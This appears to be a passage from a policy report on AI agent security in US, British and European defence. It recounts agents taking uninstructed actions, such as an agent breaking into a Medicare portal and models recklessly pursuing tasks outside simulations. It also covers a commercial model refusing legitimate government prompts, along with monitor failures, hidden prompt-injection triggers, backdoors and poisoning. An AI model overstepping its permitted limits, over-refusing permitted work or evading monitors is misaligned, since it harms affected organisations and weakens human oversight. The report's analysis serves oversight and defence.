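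Vetting has no direct equivalent. The closest substitute is to test how an agent behaves when it can't finish a task by permitted means.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), dated 16 October, calls these events control incidents. (The US government now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI".) A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the limits of a task or keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so the Medicare breach can count even if OpenAI never told its agent not to break into government websites.

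"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent leaks files because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the leak is not primarily a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, though the Medicare breach was both.

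This distinction is sensible for a final report but hard to apply in the first hour. A security officer who sees an agent copying personnel files can't tell from that alone whether somebody hijacked it. The officer should stop the agent before classifying the incident.

The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October and named three kinds of harm:

- **Unsanctioned network activity:** agents get past restrictions and interact with systems or tools they have no permission to use.
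- **Data exfiltration:** agents move sensitive data to places where it should not be.
- **System compromise:** agents find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain access.

The Medicare breach fits the first and third examples. It fits the second less clearly, because the agent took non-public files that may not have been sensitive. The list is not exhaustive, and the full guidance also mentions unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery.

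The NSA's announcement refers to actions "with real-world impacts", but under the guidance a control incident need not affect anybody outside. The broader definition is more useful to an agency, because staff should record when an agent bypasses a restriction on an internal server, even if it does no harm. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

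*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. None of the events above fits that description. OpenAI's agent exceeded its task, but nothing in the published account suggests that the company was unable to stop it.

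### Ten practices, applied to Medicare

The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It groups ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | How they apply to the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limits on websites and tools might have prevented the breach; drills might have settled whom to call |
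| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | An alert on 19 June could have saved up to 54 days |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence. 6. Shutting down the activity | OpenAI had kept enough records to find the breach later, but too late to interrupt it |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before agents resume | OpenAI could have looked for the same behaviour before similar runs continued |
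| Report | 8. Coordinating with those affected. 9. Notifying government. 10. Informing the public | Prompt notice after 12 August could have saved most of another 29 days |

Monitoring would have saved the most time, but it is the hardest to do well at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000, a billion runs produce 10,000 false alarms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that AI companies have come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents, and the scale of the task partly explains why. Johnson reports that the guidance warns against depending on AI monitors alone. It would be more practical for software to sort the alerts and for people to examine the serious ones, starting with any that involve a government website.

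Notifying Services Australia promptly would have saved less time, but it would have needed no new technology. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and someone could have called the agency that week. The company may have needed some days to check what the agent had done, but it could have sent an incomplete warning first.

The remaining nine days depended on the government. Services Australia had a channel for outside reports, as the guidance recommends, but staff checked it only once a day and the warning arrived among ordinary tip-offs. If OpenAI had notified a central cyber authority at the same time, the prime minister's office would not have had to wait for Services Australia to find the warning in its inbox and pass it up.

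### Bad test set-ups, or a property of capable agents?

There is good evidence that the tests were badly set up. Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop, where Johnson's article appeared, that the companies' test environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four other incidents in which staff had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The Hugging Face agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation. On this reading, a company that tells a model to attack a network should make sure the network is not real, and proper isolation would remove most of the problem.

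The Medicare case is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent needed web access to do that. Even a strict list of approved sites might not have prevented the breach, since a portal for Medicare statistics is an obvious place to look for data on Australian medical spending. Limiting what the agent could send to a site might have worked better than limiting which sites it could visit.

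Anthropic's own findings are also evidence that set-up errors were not the only cause. The company judged Claude's behaviour in the four incidents misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Some of the actions Anthropic disclosed in October occurred during internal use rather than in tests.

Official advice increasingly expects such behaviour. The American agencies tell organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that progress has outpaced several methods of overseeing AI, and that risks now appear while developers are still building a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published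 in September, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

Both readings can be true. Poor isolation explains why the agents reached real organisations, and their persistence explains why they did harm there. Persistence matters more to an agency that deploys agents, because it will connect them to real systems on purpose. But the evidence doesn't show how often deployed agents would do such harm. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of a public product, and none of the companies has published a comparable rate for agents that have them.

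On a platform as large as GenAI.mil, even a very low rate of incidents could matter. If suppliers reported their incidents along with the total number of runs, an authorising official could estimate how many incidents to expect.

### Agents on an agency's own network

An agent inside an agency's network is already past the outer defences, so it may be able to reach a small flaw that an outsider could not. The first defence is to limit the agent's permissions, as the guidance for GenAI.mil's users also advises, and the incidents suggest a few others.

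Before granting permission, the authorising official should ask for a blocked-task test. Testers build an isolated copy of the network, add a few deliberate weaknesses, and give the agent tasks it can't finish within its permissions. They count how often it stops and reports the obstacle, and how often it looks for a way around it. Even if the agent behaves well in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For example, 300 trials without a failure rule out a rate much above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.1 per cent.

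The agency also has to detect such incidents itself. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, but on a classified network the supplier may have no access to the records. An early NGC2 prototype kept no log of users' actions, so running an agent on it would have been very risky.

Staff need to be able to stop one agent without stopping everything. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that existing incident procedures don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. If investigators can't establish how far an incident has spread, they may suspend far more than necessary. In a military headquarters, that could mean shutting down a supply system during an operation because one agent read the wrong folder. Giving each agent its own credentials makes it possible to suspend that agent alone, though staff should also check other agents built on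 the same model before letting them continue.

The contract should set a deadline for the supplier to report control incidents elsewhere that involve the same model, and name a desk that is staffed day and night. Official procedures may eventually cover this. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists updating NIST's incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

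## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the supplier as a security risk

Agencies use contracts to set duties for suppliers, but a supplier can also use a contract to limit what the agency does with a model. In early 2026, two such limits led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had been using the company's Claude models for classified work. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The case against Anthropic was based instead on the company's influence over its own product.

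### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The most detailed public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, and that July it and Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

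Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth's January strategy memo made similar wording compulsory in AI contracts. Under such a term, a supplier cannot add limits beyond the law, and the government's lawyers decide, at least at first, what the law allows.

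Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military planned to do than about who should make the final decision.

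On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that he had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Pentagon staff then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

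### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth acted under two laws that define supply chain risk differently, so Anthropic brought two cases. The older law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

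Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that section 3252 covers covert acts, so it doesn't apply to an open argument about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to reply beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other suppliers.

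Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects that the ruling gives too little weight to operational uncertainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier it relies on for critical missions.

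The appeals court had already refused to suspend the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order of 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war. Anthropic estimated the harm from all the government's measures together at several billion dollars in lost revenue in 2026.

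On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, since its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but he disagreed with her on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

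Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, because it lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that on the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not announced a decision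 by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force for now.

### A four-page risk assessment

The security case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Department rules for section 3252 assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation. Judge Lin found that this broke the rules.

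The arrangement was poor, whatever the rules required, because a negotiator who has just failed to get a term accepted may sincerely see the other side as untrustworthy. An independent assessor might have asked for evidence. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but didn't explain how. It also didn't discuss less drastic measures, such as extra tests on new versions or removing Claude from only the most sensitive systems. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument about time, but it doesn't supply the technical explanation missing from the memo.

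### What a supplier can change on a closed network

Anthropic gives the Pentagon or its contractor a finished model, which then runs on systems that Anthropic does not control. Two of the company's executives described the arrangement in sworn statements:

- The weights stay the same after installation, and Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down the model.
- Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.
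- To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud provider test it on realistic tasks before anyone installs it.

These statements come from an interested party, but the government offered no evidence against them, and its case changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his next declaration, he discussed only the danger of new versions, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". An agency can check much of this itself by blocking outgoing connections, listing who holds administrator accounts and comparing the fingerprint of the running file with that of the file it approved.

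A model on the supplier's own servers is much more exposed to interference, because the supplier can replace the version, tighten a filter or close an account within minutes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The episode still shows that safety training designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

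### The argument, premise by premise

The government made its case in memos, declarations and court hearings. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. American forces depend on Claude.
2. Anthropic can change, restrict or withdraw it.
3. Anthropic has shown that it will set limits on military use.
4. Anthropic is therefore a security risk.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and he is unlikely to have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply something he could easily replace. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, about 190 days after the removal order, that the transfer was still under way. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move.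 The Pentagon was able to switch, as Anthropic said, but switching took more than six months.

Anthropic points out that it can't alter a model once it is installed. Judge Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. This is the strongest part of the government's case. Judge Lin relied on the Pentagon's tests, which the government had not shown to be inadequate. These tests should expose a model that refuses ordinary military tasks, but TrojAI's results suggest they could easily miss a well-hidden trigger.

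But the same is true of every supplier. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Its competitors' models are black boxes too, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. The remaining issue was trust, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on a "very real prospect of new red lines".

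Michael cited two episodes besides the contract dispute as evidence that Anthropic would impose limits. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a forbidden use. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and he said publicly that the company had never tried to limit its technology case by case.

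The phone call is the more troubling of the two, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If the commander had gone ahead without calling, Claude would have kept running, and the result would have been a breach of contract.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises if "security risk" means sabotage. Judge Lin wrote that the government had not explained why Anthropic's open insistence on two restrictions led to a fear of poisoned models. That openness is, if anything, weak evidence against sabotage, since a company planning it would have good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The majority avoided this problem by holding that the 2018 act does not require malice. The conclusion then follows much more easily, but it would also follow for almost any supplier that trains its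 own models and won't accept the government's terms.

Other government actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, although Anthropic could still have poisoned an update after signing a contract. Officials later discussed uses for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the NSA reportedly began deploying it. The interest in Mythos is easier to reconcile with the designation, because an agency might accept a model for finding software flaws but not for use with weapons.

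### Refusing, withdrawing and sabotaging

The word "risk" covered several different things in this dispute. The table separates four of them.

| What a supplier might do | Is it possible on a closed government network? | How the agency would find out | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a use in the contract | Yes, but the supplier may be unable to enforce it | By reading the contract | A disagreement over policy |
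| Train a model to refuse | Yes, before delivery | By testing the model on the real task | A disagreement over policy if disclosed; a failure of reliability if it surprises users |
| Switch off a service | No, if the agency controls the installed model; yes, if the supplier hosts it | At once | A security risk: loss of availability |
| Alter a model secretly | Only through a new version that the agency installs | Perhaps never | A security risk: loss of integrity |

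Anthropic openly did the first, and its commercial model did something like the second at the health agency. The published record has no example of Anthropic switching off a military service or secretly altering a model. The Pentagon said in March that it was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious changes, and its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any.

A policy disagreement can still matter a great deal to an agency. A unit that plans around a use the contract forbids may have to redo its plans. The usual remedy is to negotiate or buy from someone else, as with any unsuitable product. Extra scans and tests would not resolve the disagreement. They are needed for secret alteration, which no contract term can rule out and which the agency has to look for even in models from friendly suppliers.

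Punishing suppliers for open refusals also creates a security risk. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude was not reliable enough for them. An authorising official would want to know that before approving that use. A supplier that has seen how Anthropic was treated may keep similar doubts to itself.

### NSPM-11: no disabling without approval

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were in progress, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it requires contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can block an AI system's use, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*,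 Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explains this requirement as a ban on doing any of these things without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is a better security rule than a test of whether a supplier can be trusted, because it applies to every supplier and technical staff can check it by finding out who can reach the system and who can install an update. If Anthropic's sworn statements are accurate, Claude Gov on a closed network already met most of this rule's requirements. But a contract clause cannot guarantee that an approved update is safe.

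NSPM-11 also directs agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They can terminate for default, which means the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which doesn't require the government to prove fault. Ending a contract is milder than a supply-chain designation, which also shuts a company out of other firms' defence work. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, and a supplier can't easily tell whether two refusals on principle would count.

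Nguyen thinks the dispute raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what the government may lawfully do with it. In his view, NSPM-11 settles the first in the government's favour but leaves the second partly open, because it prohibits unlawful surveillance without specifying whether companies, officials, courts or Congress should decide what counts as unlawful. He wants Congress to write the surveillance ban into law, along with the new rules on weapons and funding for independent tests. This would meet part of Anthropic's objection, since a supplier has less reason to write its own limits into a contract if a statute already contains them.

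Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He approves of making commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts whether this administration will respect the checks that make that responsibility meaningful, so he wants Congress to keep watching.

### The urgent patch

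Security patches are a hard case for the no-modification rule. Suppose a supplier discovers that a certain phrase, hidden in a document, makes its agents email the files they are reading to a stranger, and its engineers write a fix overnight. The supplier can install the fix on its public service immediately, but the Pentagon's closed copy has to wait for approval.

If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw on any given day, the risk is 2 per cent over a one-day wait and about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) over a ten-day wait. Letting the supplier install urgent fixes by itself could shorten the wait, but the supplier, or somebody who had stolen its credentials, could then use the same route to deliver a poisoned update.

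The rule can still work in this example if approval is quick. An official with authority to approve emergency fixes should be on call at weekends, with automated tests ready to run. Meanwhile the agency can disconnect the agents from email, because the rule restricts companies and does not stop the government from disabling its own system. The contract should also define "materially". A small repair to the software around the model might need only a brief check, while new weights would need the full set of tests.

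A supplier might also want to stop a model altogether. If it learned that its agents had started breaking into other organisations' systems, as several did in 2026, it could suspend the copies on its own servers but not a copy on a military network. It would have to warn the agency and rely on the agency's staff to shut the model down.

### Several suppliers

Nguyen describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot easily walk away from". NSPM-11 calls for the rapid introduction of competing models so that no company becomes a choke point. GenAI.mil already offers three such models.

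Spare suppliers greatly reduce the risk of losing the service. If each of three suppliers had a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and those chances were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be about 0.01 per cent. In practice the chances aren't independent, since suppliers may rely on the same cloud company or chips. Competition also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, as Hegseth made clear when he told Amodei about the other companies he could choose from.

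However, using more suppliers increases the chance of receiving a bad model. If each of three suppliers had a 1 per cent chance of delivering a poisoned model, the chance of receiving at least one would be about 3 per cent. Using one supplier's model to check another's output could reduce the damage, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Testing is the larger everyday burden. An agency that has 20 uses for one model and receives four new versions a year needs 80 rounds of tests. With three models it needs 240, unless it limits some models to certain uses. Instructions and agents built for one model may also behave differently on another, so in an emergency staff can rely on a second model only for the uses on which the agency has already tested it.

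Excluding Anthropic works against this policy because it removes one of the few companies able to build the most capable models. Horowitz asks how the United States will benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The Pentagon answers that a supplier with a veto is worse than no supplier. This argument is much less persuasive for Anthropic, whose only veto was a clause in a contract that the Pentagon was free to end, than it would be for a company that could switch off a weapon in use.

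## British and European rules for assuring military AI

The Pentagon's memo against Anthropic warned that the company could interfere with Claude but did not explain how. In British defence, a team that wants to use a potentially dangerous system has to write a safety case explaining why the system is safe enough for a stated use. Since November 2024, teams have also had to follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI.

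### Whom the directive binds

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to all Ministry of Defence (MOD) staff who develop, buy or use AI, from the first research until a system leaves service. It covers planning tools, language models for personnel work, and software that recognises objects in surveillance images. It excludes public search engines and predictive text, and also excludes common office assistants when their output carries little risk. The same assistant might therefore be exempt when it drafts an invitation but covered when it summarises reports for a commander.

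The directive applies to suppliers indirectly, through project teams, which must require them to demonstrate their competence and make a convincing case that any third-party software has not undermined confidence in the product. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it, but must assess and manage the extra risk. MOD expected teams to do this often, and called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the tools for meeting it did not exist yet.

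Each of MOD's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that competent people are managing the risks of AI there. Every year the organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had RAISOs. RAISOs do not test or certify systems, according to MOD's review of their work, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), so they are not the British equivalent of American authorising officials.

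### From risk rating to approval

Who approves a British project depends on its risk. For each use of AI, the team rates the ethical risk by combining the likelihood of harm with its impact. Ethical risk here includes unreliability and poor security. The ratings are minor, moderate, major, severe and critical. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks need oversight from the centre of defence, for example from the committee that approves investments. The most serious cases go to the second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

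The rating covers residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so it can understate the actual risk. Suppose a team rates a target-recognition tool as major without human review but moderate with it. If the reviewers accept nearly everything the tool identifies, the project will have been approved at too low a level. Teams should have to test a safeguard before using it to justify a lower rating.

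MOD also specifies the evidence that a team needs. Much of it concerns the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work. The team must:

- test the system throughout those conditions, including realistic rare cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them
- keep separate data for training, testing and final verification
- record where the data came from, starting at the point of collection
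- analyse threats to the data, the supply chain and the finished model, including poisoning and misleading inputs
- tell the person who owns the risk about every known vulnerability that remains

There is little public evidence of how well this works. In its 2025 review, the MOD said its progress was at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management, and that over half of its organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics. But this is a self-assessment, and the number of projects officials had refused or halted would be more informative. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the directive's requirements. It identified eight areas of difficulty, including judging whether the evidence and argument are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

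The Defence AI Centre, MOD's technical unit for AI, issued a practitioner's handbook in 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as a guide to meeting the directive, with standard model and system summaries for teams to fill in. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website. MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no revised version seems to have appeared.

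### A safety case for a ship detector

Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the public inquiry that followed, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. A safety case makes a claim about a system, such as "it finds ships in winter", and presents evidence for it, such as a test in which the system found 95 per cent of ships. It also includes an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example by showing that the test images resemble winter conditions.

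MOD's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) explains the usual British test, under which an employer weighs a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. A safety case therefore does not have to show that nothing can go wrong. MOD issued a new version of this policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), on 1 September 2026 as part of a wider reform of the ministry.

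Suppose the navy wants a tool that flags ships in satellite images of one strait. The main claim is that the tool is good enough to decide which images trained analysts look at first. The case for that claim might depend on five smaller claims, the last three about security.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds 95 per cent of ships | It found 1,900 of 2,000 ships in test images | The images show the same strait in every season | The test images may be too similar to the training images |
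| Analysts find the ships it misses | Office rules require them to look at every image | The tool changes only the order | On a busy day nobody reaches the last images |
| Nobody has tampered with the model | Its fingerprint matches, the data records are complete and a backdoor scan found nothing | These checks cover the main ways to alter it | The supplier wrote the records, and scans miss some triggers |
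| An enemy cannot easily hide a ship | A red team tried nets, paint and printed patches | These are the cheapest methods | An enemy may think of another |
| Outsiders cannot learn what it detects | Only cleared staff can use it, and logs record each query | An attacker would need many queries or a copy of the model | The supplier may keep a copy for retraining |

Safety engineers call an objection to such a case a defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides a defeater into what the flaw is, where it lies in the case and why it matters. For the first claim, the flaw could be an inflated score, located in the test images. Engineers usually cut a large satellite image into small tiles. If they shuffle the tiles before dividing them into training and test sets, some test tiles will show the same water in the same light as training tiles.

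Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 test ships were in tiles of this kind. The tool found 1,188 of them, or 99 per cent, but only 712 of the other 800, or 89 per cent. The total is still 1,900 of 2,000, so the case reports 95 per cent, but the navy should expect about 89 per cent on new images. MOD's directive recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, which would prevent this error.

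The fourth claim has a different weakness, because an enemy can choose when to sail. If the tool finds 97 per cent of ships in calm water and 50 per cent in rough water, and the sea is rough one day in ten, it finds about 92 per cent on average. That average is useful for estimating how many fishing boats the tool will miss in a year. But a smuggler who waits for rough water has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, so a security claim needs figures for the worst conditions an enemy could choose.

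### The European Defence Agency's list of risks

The EU's AI Act excludes systems for military, defence or national security purposes, as Voutaz notes in *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement office. European defence ministries must therefore rely on their own rules and on shared guidance. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a working group's annex on risk, would help a team look for weaknesses in a case like the navy's. It describes the possible damage from each risk, the qualities to measure and the mitigations, which it groups into 16 classes.

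The working group links poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks to stages of a model's life cycle. In an oracle attack, someone queries the model to copy it or reconstruct its training data.

| Attack | When it happens | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Verify where data came from and remove malicious samples |
| Evasion | Testing or use | Monitor the model, train it on manipulated examples and add defences to it |
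| Oracle | Use | Monitor the model, look for injected data, update more often and add defences |

Other mitigations deal with ordinary failures. They include rules for labelling images, spare hardware, software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and training for staff who may have to work without the AI. The working group warns that no single defence stops every attack and that some make the model perform worse.

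It also advises teams to adapt their measures to how the model will be used. If a model misreads one frame of a video, the next frame may correct the mistake, but a satellite that passes over the strait once a day won't provide another image until the next day. The annex is weaker on secrecy. The only damage it lists from oracle attacks is that an enemy might degrade the model's performance at a chosen moment. For the ship detector, the leak itself could be worse, because reconstructed training images might show which ports the satellites had been watching. The annex also has no scale for likelihood or severity, so a team could use it to find risks but not to decide whether they are acceptable.

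### From the satellite to the minister

Detecting ships is only one step in producing intelligence. Voutaz describes a cycle of six stages. He groups the risks by subject, but most of them can be matched to a stage of the cycle. Suppose a minister asks whether a foreign port is exporting weapons.

- **Direction.** Staff turn the question into a plan. They may start by asking how they could use AI instead of whether the problem needs it.
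- **Collection.** Satellites, cameras and social media supply the data. Heat and humidity change with the seasons, which badly affects detectors that use thermal cameras. An enemy can also publish generated images that show vehicles or troops in the wrong place.
- **Processing.** Software finds ships, which is harder in bad weather or if the crew has used camouflage. It may then combine the images with phone pictures and online posts from the same place and time, so one wrong position could attach somebody else's posts to a ship.
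- **Analysis.** People tend to stick to the first answer they see. Voutaz cites research in which giving users more time improved joint decisions when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, although agencies often adopt AI to save time.
- **Dissemination.** A generative model always produces an answer, so missing evidence can become a confident sentence in the minister's report.
- **Feedback.** The minister asks a new question. If the report was wrong, the next round of collection may concentrate on the wrong port.

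Errors accumulate from stage to stage. If the detector and the match with other sources are each right 90 per cent of the time, the written summary is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right about 77 per cent of the time. The minister may see only the sentence "Two ships left with missiles on board", but would need to know how uncertain each stage was to judge how far to rely on it.

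Models also go out of date. Voutaz calls for a broad benchmark to measure how well modern models perform as the world changes. He still described it as missing when he republished the study in April (Voutaz, 2026).

### Compared with the American procedure

In both the United States and Britain, the burden of proof is on the team that wants to use a system. An American team mainly has to show that it has applied safeguards from a list, or recorded why it has not, while a British safety case must also explain why the evidence is enough. Some American specialists want a similar approach. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses the Pentagon's needs, proposes organising all the evidence around explicit claims. But Hegseth's order to remove "blockers" works against this approach, since officials may now have to justify keeping a check.

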